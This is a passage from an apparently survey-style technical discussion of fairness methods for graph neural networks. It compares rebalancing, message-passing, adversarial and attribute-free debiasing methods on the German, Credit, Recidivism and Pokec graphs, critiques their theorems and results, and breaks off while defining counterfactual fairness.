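1. Count the person and their neighbours by group. If both groups are present, keep everyone from the smaller side and sample the same number from the larger.
2. If only one group is present, keep a quarter of the neighbours or four people, whichever is more.
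3. When sampling, favour neighbours whose own surroundings are balanced.

For the third step, BeMap gives each neighbour a score of $1/(|n_0 - n_1| + 1)$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ count the people from each group within two hops of that neighbour. A neighbour surrounded by 10 people from one group and 9 from the other scores ½, while one surrounded by 30 and 1 scores 1/30, so BeMap is 15 times as likely to pick the first.

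The method is based on the idea that if everyone's neighbourhood has the same mix of groups, both groups' averages move towards a common centre. Lin and colleagues prove this for neighbourhoods of at least four people, but they again assume that the graph's links are independent of people's features, which is not true of any similarity graph.

On the larger Pokec sample, the GCN version of BeMap cut the parity gap from 8.9 points to 1.5, while AUROC fell from 76.4 to 73.0. Without the third step, the gap was 5.0. On Recidivism, balancing without the third step lowered the equal opportunity gap from 5.8 to 3.3 and accuracy from 85.9% to 81.8%. On Credit, the equal opportunity gap fell from 15.4 to 11.7 and accuracy from 75.8% to 75.0%. Lin and colleagues report that adding the third step reduced both gaps further on every dataset.

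BeMap works poorly for people who have few neighbours from the other group. Yang and colleagues found that 42,783 of the 67,797 people (63%) in the larger Pokec sample have none. For these people, BeMap shrinks the neighbourhood without balancing it, so part of its success on that sample probably comes from averaging over fewer people. In the denser version of the Credit graph, a typical cardholder over 25 has about 99 neighbours, only two of whom are 25 or under. Including the cardholder's own record, BeMap would keep about four of the 100.

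Lu and colleagues weaken links instead of balancing them. Their method, subgraph filtering, marks a link between two people in the same group if they have a neighbour in common or if at least one of them has an unusually large number of links. During training, the model drops each marked link with probability $p$ and otherwise multiplies its message by $\gamma$. They tried values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and of $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.9, so a marked link keeps between 49% and 81% of its weight on average.

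The two conditions may exclude very little in a similarity graph, because people with similar records usually have neighbours in common. If the method marks every same-group link in the German graph, the strongest of these settings lowers the same-group share of the total weight from 80% to 67%, still above the 57% expected by chance. Besides filtering, the method penalises the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities during training, and the penalty grows over the first 100 rounds. Lu and colleagues report smaller parity gaps with a limited loss of accuracy in experiments on five datasets, including German and a sparse version of Credit, but they do not prove a limit on the gap.

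### Rewriting the averaging rule

Another group of methods keeps all the links and changes the calculation. They start from the fact that ordinary averaging is one step towards solving an optimisation problem. Let $X$ hold everyone's vectors before averaging and $F$ the vectors after it. The problem, with a term for fairness added at the end, is

$$\min_F\; \frac{\lambda_s}{2}\sum_{(u,v)}\left\lVert \frac{F_u}{\sqrt{d_u+1}} - \frac{F_v}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\right\rVert^2 + \frac12\lVert F - X\rVert^2 + \lambda_f\, U(F)$$

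where the sum runs over all links and $d_u$ is person $u$'s number of neighbours. The first term makes linked people's vectors similar, the second keeps them close to their starting values, and $U$ measures the difference between the groups. Without $U$, one step towards the solution is

$$F \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\tilde{A}F + \gamma X, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_s}$$

Here $\tilde{A}F$ is the GCN's weighted average over neighbours, and $\gamma X$ mixes some of each person's own starting vector back in.

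Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, choose as $U$ the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. Their rule, fair message passing (FMP), has five steps in each round:

1. Average over neighbours and mix in the starting vectors, as above.
2. Shift the two groups' vectors in opposite directions, using the correction from the previous round.
3. Measure the difference that remains between the groups' average probabilities and add it to the correction.
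4. Cap the correction at $\lambda_f$.
5. Go back to the vectors from step 1 and apply the updated correction.

If one group keeps getting higher probabilities, the correction grows each round until the difference disappears or the correction reaches the cap.

Zhu and colleagues instead compare the groups' whole distributions of vectors. They measure the similarity of two people as $k(F_u, F_v) = e^{-\alpha\lVert F_u - F_v\rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Their $U$, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. It is zero when the two distributions match. The new averaging rule, GMMD, is

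$$F \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\tilde{A}F + \gamma X + 4\gamma\lambda_f\alpha\, PF$$

For two people in different groups, the entry in $P$ is their similarity divided by $N_0N_1$, the product of the group sizes. For two people in the same group $t$, it is minus their similarity divided by $N_t^2$. The diagonal entries make each row add up to zero. Each round therefore pulls a person towards similar people in the other group and pushes them away from similar people in their own. Both effects apply whether or not the graph links the two people. A simpler version, GMMD-S, keeps only the pull towards the other group.

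Zhu and colleagues tested these rules on all three graphs. The table also includes a GCN trained with the same discrepancy as a penalty on its predictions, with the averaging unchanged.

| | German: AUROC | German: parity gap | Credit: AUROC | Credit: parity gap | Recidivism: AUROC | Recidivism: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.1 | 35.2 | 73.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 | 7.4 |
| GCN with penalty | 72.4 | 7.6 | 69.8 | 2.3 | 86.7 | 7.3 |
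| FMP | 68.2 | 6.5 | 69.4 | 5.2 | 87.0 | 6.9 |
| GMMD | 74.0 | 2.1 | 71.6 | 1.6 | 88.2 | 2.8 |
| GMMD-S | 73.1 | 0.9 | 71.8 | 2.3 | 89.1 | 1.7 |

Among the corrected models, GMMD and GMMD-S have the smallest gaps and usually the better AUROC. GMMD's result on Credit is less impressive, though, because at its cut-off the model seems to make the same prediction for nearly all cardholders. Its accuracy is 78.1% and its F1 is 87.6. About 78% of the cardholders in Yeh and Lien's data did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone gives 77.9% accuracy and the same F1. GMMD does still rank the cardholders, as its AUROC shows. The same problem appears to occur on the German graph when GIN replaces the GCN inside GMMD. The parity gap is then only 0.2 points, but accuracy is 70.3%, about what a lender gets by approving everyone.

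FMP's reported results differ widely between studies. On Recidivism, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 87.0 and a gap of 6.9 points after searching for good settings. Lin and colleagues used default settings and measured an AUROC of 61.8 and a gap of 22.4 points, both far worse than an ordinary GCN's.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap in average predicted probabilities, which falls as people in different groups become more similar. But the similarity enters the limit only through the factor

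$$3 - \Big(\frac{1}{N_0} + \frac{1}{N_1}\Big)\bar{k}$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between the groups and can't exceed 1. The German groups have 690 and 310 people, so raising $\bar{k}$ from 0 to 1 lowers this factor from 3 to 2.995. The theorem is too loose to explain why the measured gap fell from 35 points to 2.

### Equal averages, unequal decisions

*FairProp* replaces the fairness term with a constraint that the groups' average vectors lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other. It can also penalise the spread of vectors within each group. Each layer first averages over neighbours as above, then moves everyone's vectors by the smallest amount that satisfies the constraint. When $\delta$ is zero, the second step shifts all vectors in a group by the same amount, so that the group's average equals the average over everyone.

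The paper proves that repeating these layers converges to the single best solution of the constrained problem. It contrasts this with FMP, whose fairness term is not convex, so its steps may not reach the best solution. The proof covers the averaging stage for given starting vectors, but not the training of the network that produces them.

A second result limits only the "soft" parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates, because decisions depend on whether each score clears a cut-off. In the example of six applicants, one layer on the original links gives average scores of 5.72 in group 0 and 4.28 in group 1. Equalising these averages lowers every score in group 0 by 0.72 and raises every score in group 1 by 0.72.

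| Applicant | Group | Will repay? | One layer | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | yes | 7.00 | 6.28 |
| B | 0 | yes | 5.67 | 4.94 |
| C | 0 | no | 4.50 | 3.78 |
| D | 1 | yes | 5.50 | 6.22 |
| E | 1 | yes | 4.33 | 5.06 |
| F | 1 | no | 3.00 | 3.72 |

Both groups now average 5, but the lender approves one of three applicants in group 0 and two of three in group 1. The parity gap is still 33.3 points and the equal opportunity gap is still 50 points, but group 0 is now the disadvantaged one.

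The limit on the soft gap can be weak too. For two classes it is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\Big(\lVert W\rVert\,\delta + 2\max_k \sqrt{\text{tr}(WC_kW^\top)}\Big)$$

where $W$ holds the final classifier's weights and $C_k$ describes how much the vectors vary within group $k$. Setting $\delta$ to zero removes only the first term. The square root is the spread of the classifier's raw scores within a group. If it equals 1, the theorem guarantees only that the soft gap is below 71 points. Reducing the spread would tighten the limit, but a model needs some spread within each group to tell repayers from defaulters.

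In experiments on classifying people, *FairProp* reports the smallest parity gap among the methods it compares, so giving groups equal average vectors may reduce the gap more in practice than the theorem guarantees. When the model predicts a number instead of a class, groups with equal average vectors always have equal average predictions, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

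FMP, GMMD and FairProp use group membership in their averaging rules. This is a practical drawback because a lender using these rules as designed would have to give the model each applicant's gender or age to score them. Subgraph filtering needs the attribute only during training.

### Adding information from the other group

Yang and colleagues object to dropping links or masking features because doing so also discards information that has nothing to do with the sensitive attribute. Their method, FairSIN, adds features instead. For each person $v$ with neighbours in the other group, it averages those neighbours' features to get $x_v^{\text{diff}}$. It then trains a small MLP to predict this average from the person's own features, so that it also has an estimate for people with no such neighbours. The GNN receives

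$$\tilde{x}_v = x_v + \delta\cdot\text{MLP}(x_v)$$

Suppose that repayment marks average $+m$ in one group and $-m$ in the other, and that neighbours from the other group are typical of it. The new features then average $(1-\delta)m$ and $-(1-\delta)m$. A $\delta$ of 1 removes the difference, and a larger value reverses it. Yang and colleagues found that $\delta = 1$ worked best on both Pokec samples.

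The full method repeats the addition at every layer and trains a second network to recover the sensitive attribute. The next table shows the results on the Recidivism graph, with the plain GNN first and FairSIN second.

| GNN | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.6 → 87.7 | 6.9 → 4.6 | 5.3 → 2.8 |
| GIN | 83.5 → 86.5 | 7.6 → 4.4 | 6.2 → 4.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 88.1 → 88.7 | 1.1 → 0.6 | 2.6 → 1.5 |

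Accuracy didn't fall in any of the three cases, which supports the argument for adding instead of deleting. For the GCN, the added features alone reduced the parity gap to 5.7 points, and the second network alone to 5.9.

Replacing the GCN with a plain GraphSAGE reduced the parity gap more than applying FairSIN to the GCN did. But on the same dataset, Lin and colleagues measured a gap of 9.0 points for GraphSAGE, slightly larger than for their GCN, so changing the GNN does not reliably reduce the gap.

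FairSIN's reasoning is weakest for similarity graphs, where a person's neighbours from the other group are not typical of that group. A man's female neighbours have records similar to his, so adding the average of their features to his own mostly repeats what his record already contains and cancels little of the difference between men and women.

### Rebalancing people instead of links

FairGB, the method in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, treats unequal numbers of training examples as a main source of unfairness. The simplest way to rebalance is to divide people by group and label and give each of the four categories the same total weight. In the German data, the weights would be:

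| | People | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, good risk | 499 | 0.50 |
| Group 0, bad risk | 191 | 1.31 |
| Group 1, good risk | 201 | 1.24 |
| Group 1, bad risk | 109 | 2.29 |

After rebalancing, good credit risks carry half of each group's weight. Group membership alone no longer helps predict repayment, so the classifier is less likely to rely on it, even if averaging makes it easy to detect. The paper found that simple rebalancing of this kind can match or beat more elaborate fair GNNs.

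FairGB creates new training examples by blending the neighbourhoods of people who differ in group or label, and adjusts each category's weight according to how strongly it is changing the model during training. Blending works better for quantities such as loan size than for codes, because a value halfway between two codes for a loan's purpose is meaningless. Rebalancing also shifts the predicted probabilities. A model trained as if half of all borrowers default will overstate the risk of each loan, so the lender has to adjust the model's scores or the cut-off before using them.

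### Do the corrected models still use the graph?

On a similarity graph, dropping or weakening links may improve fairness only because it makes the model behave more like an MLP, which already has all the information in the links. In the example of eight applicants, balancing led to exactly the same decisions as the MLP.

Zhu and colleagues' own tests on the German graph give this objection some support. They removed the averaging over neighbours, the fairness term, or both from GMMD. With both removed, the update rule does not change the starting vectors, which come from an MLP.

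| Model on the German graph | AUROC | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 74.1 | 73.4 | 35.2 |
| GMMD without the fairness term | 73.8 | 74.4 | 6.1 |
| GMMD without averaging | 67.1 | 70.8 | 0.8 |
| GMMD without either | 69.0 | 73.2 | 2.9 |
| Full GMMD | 74.0 | 72.3 | 2.1 |

GMMD narrowed the GCN's gap by 33 points, but 29 of those came from the design of the network rather than the fairness term. The network uses an MLP to turn each record into a pair of scores, then averages those scores over several rounds, mixing the person's own back in each time. Removing both the fairness term and the averaging narrowed the gap further. The full model's AUROC is 5 points higher than that of the version without either part, which would be a reason to keep the links if the difference is real. It may be chance, because the smaller model's AUROC has a standard deviation of 6.2 between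 runs.

The case for correcting a GNN instead of using an MLP is even weaker on the other two graphs. An MLP with no fairness correction in Qian and colleagues' experiments had almost the same AUROC and parity gap as GMMD-S on Credit, and did better on both measures on Recidivism. The MLP and GMMD-S results come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The main comparisons by Zhu, Yang and Lin and their colleagues did not include an MLP.

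Jiang and colleagues did include one, and their results are the best available evidence against the objection. Using the links didn't improve accuracy much on either Pokec sample, but FMP's parity gap was about half the MLP's.

| | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, FMP | Parity gap, MLP | Parity gap, FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec, larger sample | 70.5 | 70.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pokec, smaller sample | 72.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
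| Basketball players | 65.6 | 73.3 | 22.4 | 18.9 |

Among the basketball players, FMP was also much more accurate. Jiang and colleagues then added a fairness correction to the MLP, either a penalty on the parity gap or a second network trained to detect the attribute. They report that FMP still balanced accuracy and parity better. All three of these networks have observed ties, however. Testing the objection on the German, Recidivism and Credit graphs would require comparing the GNN with an MLP trained under the same fairness penalty.

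## Training a model to hide the sensitive attribute

Instead of changing what a network averages, researchers can change the goal of training, so that the vectors contain no trace of the sensitive attribute. Let $h$ be the vector that a GNN computes for a person, and suppose the prediction depends on nothing else. The rate of positive predictions in a group is then

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s) = \int P(\hat{y}=1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid s)\, dh$$

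If $h$ and $s$ are statistically independent, $p(h \mid s)$ is the same for both groups, so the parity gap is zero. The equal opportunity gap can still be large.

On the standard graphs, a model can equalise approval rates without losing much accuracy. On the German graph, where the groups' true repayment rates differ by 7.5 points, a lender with otherwise perfect predictions would have to approve only 23 bad risks among the 1,000 borrowers to equalise its approval rates. On the Credit graph, the minimum is about 150 wrong predictions among 30,000 cardholders.

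### What a defeated adversary proves

Independence from the sensitive attribute is hard to verify for vectors with many entries, so adversarial debiasing instead trains the GNN against an adversary, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the vectors. Training alternates between reducing the adversary's error and changing the GNN to increase that error while keeping the GNN's label predictions accurate.

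If no classifier could beat guessing, the vectors would be independent of the attribute. Let $B^*$ be the accuracy of the best possible classifier, counting both groups equally. Then

$$\Delta_{SP} \le 2B^* - 1$$

so a best accuracy of 55% limits the parity gap to 10 points. But the adversary in training is only one classifier, and a better one may exist.

A linear adversary, which predicts the group from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can fail to detect group information that the vector still contains. Suppose each applicant's vector has two entries. In group 0, half the applicants have (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). In group 1, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Under the usual logistic loss, the linear adversary can do no better than to give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to either group. But the product of the two entries is always 1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1, so it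 identifies the group exactly. A lender that approves applicants whose entries add up to more than 1 would approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, a parity gap of 50 percentage points.

Defeating a linear adversary shows only that the two groups have the same average vector. *FairProp* imposes this condition directly, and meeting it can leave the gap in decisions unchanged. Both adversarial methods described next used linear adversaries in their experiments.

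Training can also stop before the adversary has adapted to the latest vectors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training is unstable and may leave sensitive information in place. A better check is to freeze the finished vectors and train several new, more flexible classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from them. Even if they all failed, this wouldn't prove that the vectors are independent of the attribute.

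### FairGNN: guess the missing attributes, then hide them

Dai and Wang designed FairGNN for data in which few people have disclosed the attribute. In their tests, it had the region of only 200 of the 67,797 people in the larger Pokec sample. The method has four parts:

1. An estimator, which is a separate GCN, learns from the people with known attributes and predicts the attribute $\hat{s}$ for everyone else.
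2. An adversary predicts the known or estimated attribute from the vectors of the main GNN.
3. A covariance term penalises any direct relation between the attribute and the prediction, because adversarial training alone is unstable.
4. A combined loss trains all the networks together.

The combined loss is

$$\min_{\theta_G,\theta_E}\,\max_{\theta_A}\; L_C + L_E + \alpha\,|\text{Cov}(\hat{s},\hat{y})| - \beta L_A$$

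where $L_C$, $L_E$ and $L_A$ are the errors of the main classifier, the estimator and the adversary, and $\theta_G$, $\theta_E$ and $\theta_A$ are their weights. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much the two fairness terms count.

For an attribute coded 0 or 1, the covariance is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the proportion of people in one group. This factor is 0.25 on the Recidivism graph but 0.08 on Credit, where 9% of cardholders are in the younger group. The same $\alpha$ therefore penalises the same gap about a third as much on Credit as on Recidivism.

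Dai and Wang prove that wrong guesses by the estimator need not prevent parity. Let $a$ be the share of people estimated to be in group 1 who really are, and $b$ the share of people estimated to be in group 0 who are really in group 1. If the estimator's errors are unrelated to the vectors within each true group, then

$$p(h \mid \hat{s}=1) - p(h \mid \hat{s}=0) = (a-b)\,\big[p(h \mid s=1) - p(h \mid s=0)\big]$$

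When the left side is zero and $a$ differs from $b$, the true groups must also have identical distributions. If a parity gap remains between the estimated groups, the gap between the true groups can be larger. For example, when $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 30%, a gap of 2 points between the estimated groups means a gap of 4 points between the true ones.

The condition on errors is also doubtful. Dai and Wang argue that it generally holds because the estimator and the main GNN share no weights, but both use the same records and links. For example, the estimator may classify a 40-year-old cardholder as young because they spend like a typical 22-year-old, and the same spending pattern also shapes the main GNN's vector for them. FairGNN could then equalise outcomes between people the estimator classifies as young and those it classifies as old, but leave a gap between the actual age groups.

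The method worked well on the networks of observed ties that Dai and Wang tested. With a GCN, it reduced the parity gap on the larger Pokec sample from 9.9 points to 0.9, while AUROC fell only from 77.2 to 76.7. Among the basketball players, the equal opportunity gap fell from 17.8 to 1.2. Removing the estimator made the gap on Pokec much larger, and removing either the adversary or the covariance term also made it larger. Replacing the GCN estimator with an MLP made little difference, even though the MLP predicted region less well, with an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.80.

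### FairVGNN: learned masks and limited weights

A feature that hardly correlates with the attribute in people's own records can correlate strongly with it after averaging over neighbours. In the earlier calculation with 34 neighbours, 80% of them from the person's own group, averaging raises a feature's correlation with the group from 0.10 to 0.33, because individual variation cancels out faster than the group difference shrinks. Wang and colleagues found that one feature in the German graph had almost no correlation with recorded gender before averaging and a high correlation afterwards, while the correlations in the Credit graph barely changed.

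Their masking experiment also compared two ways of choosing the four features to mask. On the German graph, choosing the features most correlated with the sensitive attribute after averaging, rather than before, lowered the GCN's parity gap from 11.4 points to 8.3. It also lowered the MLP's gap from 8.3 to 6.6, although an MLP does no averaging, so part of the benefit must come from something other than the changed correlations, perhaps a luckier choice of features. On Credit, the choice of method changed neither model's results.

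The full method, FairVGNN, learns which features to mask:

1. Each feature has a probability of being kept, which training can adjust. The method draws several random masks from these probabilities and applies each to everyone's features.
2. The GNN computes vectors from the masked features, and an adversary learns to predict the attribute from them.
3. Training adjusts the probabilities to bring the adversary's output close to 0.5, with a penalty for masking too many features.
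4. The method limits the GNN's first-layer weights for each feature to between $-\epsilon p_j$ and $\epsilon p_j$, where $p_j$ is how often it kept feature $j$.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, a feature kept in 90% of the masks can have weights up to 0.09 in size, and one kept in 20% can have weights only up to 0.02. This last step, called weight clamping, is a safeguard in case the adversary fails. Wang and colleagues show that it limits the difference between the groups' average vectors after one layer, but a later layer can magnify a small difference, so clamping mainly reduces a feature's influence relative to the other features.

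They compared both adversarial methods with an ordinary GCN on the three graphs, tuning each method separately.

| | | AUROC | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 74.1 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 25.2 |
| | FairGNN | 67.4 | 69.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| | FairVGNN | 72.4 | 70.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.9 | 73.7 | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| | FairGNN | 72.0 | 73.4 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
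| | FairVGNN | 71.3 | 78.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 87.1 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| | FairGNN | 87.4 | 82.9 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| | FairVGNN | 85.7 | 84.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

On the German graph, both methods are about as accurate as approving everyone, and approving everyone would also close the gap. On Credit, FairVGNN is about as accurate as predicting "no default" for everyone. Its AUROC shows that it still ranks people by risk, so a different cut-off could produce useful decisions, but it could also change the gap. The Credit result is more convincing with GraphSAGE, where FairVGNN cut the parity gap from 15.7 to 4.9 percentage points and was right 79.9% of the time, two points more than predicting "no default" for everyone.

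Neither method hid race on the Recidivism graph. If a GNN's vectors were independent of race, its parity gap would be near zero, but both methods left gaps close to the 7.5-point difference between racial groups in the true labels.

### GRAFair: limit the information instead

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, avoid the adversary altogether. Their method, GRAFair, is based on mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The information that the vectors $Z$ contain about the graph $G$ divides into three parts:

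$$I(G;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(Y;Z \mid S) + I(G;Z \mid S,Y)$$

The first part concerns the attribute, the second concerns the label beyond what the attribute already reveals, and the third is everything else. GRAFair penalises the first and third parts and rewards the second, with a weight of $\alpha$. This simplifies to minimising

$$I(G;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z \mid S), \qquad \beta = \alpha + 1$$

Calculating these quantities exactly is infeasible for a real graph, so GRAFair uses bounds on them. For each person, the encoder computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution and samples the vector from it. The penalty grows as this distribution gets further from a standard one shared by everyone. A decoder then predicts the label from the vector and the person's sensitive attribute. Because the decoder already has the attribute, storing it in the vector would add to the penalty without improving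 the prediction.

The penalty is an upper limit on how much information the vectors can contain about anything, including the attribute, whereas an adversary's success gives only a lower limit on leakage. But the upper limit guarantees that the vectors are nearly independent of the attribute only when they contain almost no information, and then they can't predict the label either. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ between 100 and 1,000. At 1,000, keeping a feature that reveals one bit about the group improves the objective if the feature adds more than about 0.001 bits about the label.

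If a lender reuses the decoder from training, its decisions can depend directly on the attribute even when the vectors don't. Zhang and colleagues say the vectors can be used without the attribute after training, but that requires a different decoder.

Their results with a GCN also include the two adversarial methods.

| | German: F1 | German: parity gap | Credit: F1 | Credit: parity gap | Recidivism: F1 | Recidivism: parity gap |
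|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.0 | 43.2 | 80.1 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 8.5 |
| FairGNN | 81.8 | 38.3 | 76.7 | 13.5 | 78.1 | 6.5 |
| FairVGNN | 82.5 | 1.4 | 87.6 | 2.3 | 80.1 | 6.2 |
| GRAFair | 81.0 | 0.8 | 87.8 | 1.2 | 92.1 | 1.2 |

FairGNN's parity gap on the German graph is 38.3 points here and 3.5 in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, since Zhang and colleagues list a single configuration for FairGNN. With a gap of 38.3 points, someone who knew only the loan decisions could guess recorded gender correctly 69% of the time, weighting both groups equally, so adversarial training had clearly not hidden gender.

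GRAFair has the smallest gap on all three graphs, but on German it seems to approve almost everyone. Its F1 was 80.95 in all five runs, exactly the score a model would get by approving everyone when 68% of the test cases are good risks. On Credit, its F1 is also close to what a model would get by giving every borrower the same answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report AUROC, which could show whether the model still ranks borrowers.

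The Recidivism result is hard to explain for a different reason. With GraphSAGE, GRAFair reached an F1 of 99.3 and a parity gap of 1.5 points. An F1 that high means fewer than 1.4 errors per 100 people. Even if every error fell in one racial group, the parity gap would differ from the gap in the true labels by less than 3 points. Since the label gap is 7.5 points in the full dataset, the model's gap should be at least 4.7, unless the test cases were unusual. FairGT, a graph transformer in the same comparison, had an F1 of 98.0 and a more plausible gap of 5.3. Near-perfect prediction of who reoffends also strengthens the suspicion that one of the features reveals the label.

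### When the lender doesn't have the attribute

FairVGNN and GRAFair need the sensitive attribute for everyone during training, and FairGNN needs it for some people. Lenders often have it for no one. Customers may prefer not to disclose it, and Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *fair GNN-WOD* (2025) that US credit rules restrict its collection.

Fair GNN-WOD infers a substitute for the sensitive attribute. In the first stage, a network infers a hidden two-valued variable that would explain both the features and the links. A penalty keeps this variable unrelated to the label, so that the method doesn't infer an applicant's race from the bank's decision. The second stage splits each person's vector into several channels, finds those that best predict the substitute attribute, and applies a learned mask to them. It also penalises the covariance between the substitute and the prediction,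 as FairGNN does.

The first stage is the weak point because, without any known attributes, nothing ensures that the hidden variable is age or gender. Credit-card holders might divide most clearly into heavy and light spenders, and the method would then equalise outcomes between those groups. The penalty could even steer the method away from the right variable, since the true attribute is related to the label on all three standard graphs.

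The method also tries to make the channels independent by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between them. This makes their distributions similar but does not ensure that they are independent. For example, two identical copies of a channel have a discrepancy of zero but are completely dependent.

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (2026), use a small number of known values of the sensitive attribute to learn its substitute. Their method, FGLISA, learns two hidden variables for each person, one related to the attribute and one not, and trains them to be independent of each other. It relies on a causal model in which the attribute influences some features and the links, nothing influences the attribute, and the attribute has no direct effect on the label. It also assumes that the attribute affects features consistently, so that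 patterns learned from people who disclosed it apply to people who didn't.

FairGNN's combined loss also trains the estimator of the sensitive attribute, so training can reduce the covariance penalty by changing people's estimated groups instead of the model's predictions. FGLISA prevents this by estimating the attributes first and holding them fixed while it trains for fairness.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, don't estimate the attribute at all. They look at the gradient of each person's error, which measures how sharply the error would change if the person's features changed slightly. Among misclassified people in the German data, the gradients of the two groups barely overlapped. Grad2Fair uses this pattern in three steps:

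1. Train a model briefly on everyone, then continue with only the half of the training cases on which it is most confident. This is meant to exaggerate its biases.
2. For each person this model misclassifies, measure the size of the gradient and rescale it to a number $\tilde{k}$ between 0 and 1.
3. Train a new model in which each misclassified person has a weight of $1 + \lambda\tilde{k}$ and everyone else has a weight of 1.

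With $\lambda = 10$, the misclassified person with the largest gradient counts eleven times as much as someone classified correctly. The method assumes that people with large gradients come mostly from the disadvantaged group. Its theorems show that reweighting helps people who don't fit the model's shortcuts, but whether those people share a gender, race or age group depends on the data.

Of the three standard graphs, only Credit has results from all three papers. Each cell gives the plain GCN's result first and the corrected model's second.

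| | Attribute used in training | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair GNN-WOD | None, but inferred | 78.1 → 75.4 | 86.8 → 86.1 | 11.7 → 3.6 | 9.6 → 2.7 |
| FGLISA | Known for some, inferred for the rest | 78.1 → 75.8 | 86.8 → 82.5 | 11.7 → 5.8 | 9.6 → 4.7 |
| Grad2Fair | None | 73.8 → 75.0 | 82.1 → 84.2 | 11.9 → 4.7 | 9.4 → 3.6 |

All three methods cut both gaps by at least half. Yet predicting "no default" for every cardholder would beat all of them on every measure in the table, with 77.9% accuracy, an F1 of 87.6 and no gaps. None of the papers gives an AUROC for Credit, so it is unclear how well the corrected models distinguish cardholders who will default from those who won't.

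Using some people's ages did not visibly help either. FGLISA, which uses them, had a gap 2.2 points larger than fair GNN-WOD. This difference may be chance, since both gaps vary by more than a point between runs. The two papers report identical parity and equal opportunity gaps for the GCN and two other methods, which suggests that they used a similar setup.

Grad2Fair's Credit result comes from a version without its first step, which exaggerates the bias. Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that this step worked poorly on similarity graphs and that leaving it out usually made the model fairer. On the Recidivism graph with a GCN, Grad2Fair had a parity gap of 4.4 points, compared with 5.5 to 6.0 for three other methods that don't use the sensitive attribute. With GIN, its F1 on that graph fell sharply.

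### Auditing without the attribute

A lender that trains a model without the attribute still has to check whether the model is fair. It needs a measure of fairness even to choose Grad2Fair's $\lambda$, because higher values reduce the gap but also lower accuracy.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues propose GradDist, a measure of bias that doesn't require the sensitive attribute. It is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradient values among misclassified people, divided by the full range of those values. If the model treats two groups differently, each group may form its own peak. On three sets of seven artificial graphs, GradDist had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias the researchers had built in.

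Looking for two peaks in the gradients isn't enough for an audit, because it misses gaps between groups whose gradients look the same. In the larger sample of real Pokec data, the gradients of the two regional groups overlapped completely, yet the GCN's parity gap was 8.2 points. Peaks can also arise for other reasons, such as a difference between wrongly approved and wrongly refused applicants, and GradDist doesn't show which characteristic produced them.

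A lender could instead estimate each person's attribute and compare the estimated groups. Under the condition in Dai and Wang's theorem, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $a-b$, so it would be half the true gap in the earlier example. The lender could correct for this if it knew $a$ and $b$, but measuring them requires some people's true attributes. If the estimator's errors are related to the model's predictions, the correction can be wrong in either direction. Reusing the substitute attribute from training would be worse, because the model has already learned to close the gap measured with that attribute.

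The most reliable option is to obtain the true attribute for a separate sample of people. An independent auditor could hold this data so that the lender never uses it to make decisions. If a model approves about 75% of applicants, measuring the parity gap to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes about 3,600 people from each group. Measuring the equal opportunity gap takes more, because only people who repaid count, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A voluntary sample may also be unrepresentative, since the people most worried about discrimination may be the least willing to disclose their group.

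## Counterfactual fairness tested by flipping the attribute

Gaps between groups compare averages, so they can hide unequal treatment. If a lender approves ten women only because they are women and refuses ten others for the same reason, the approval rates don't change. Counterfactual fairness requires that each person's prediction would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group.

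### The causal definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined the idea with a causal model. This is a set of equations for how the sensitive attribute $s$ and background factors $b$ produce a person's record $x$. The background factors are things the data don't contain, such as how reliably someone pays. Three steps give the prediction that the person would have received in the other group:

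1. Infer the person's background factors from their actual record and group.
2. Change the group.
3. Recompute the record from the equations with the same background factors, and predict again.

A model is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$ and $s$,

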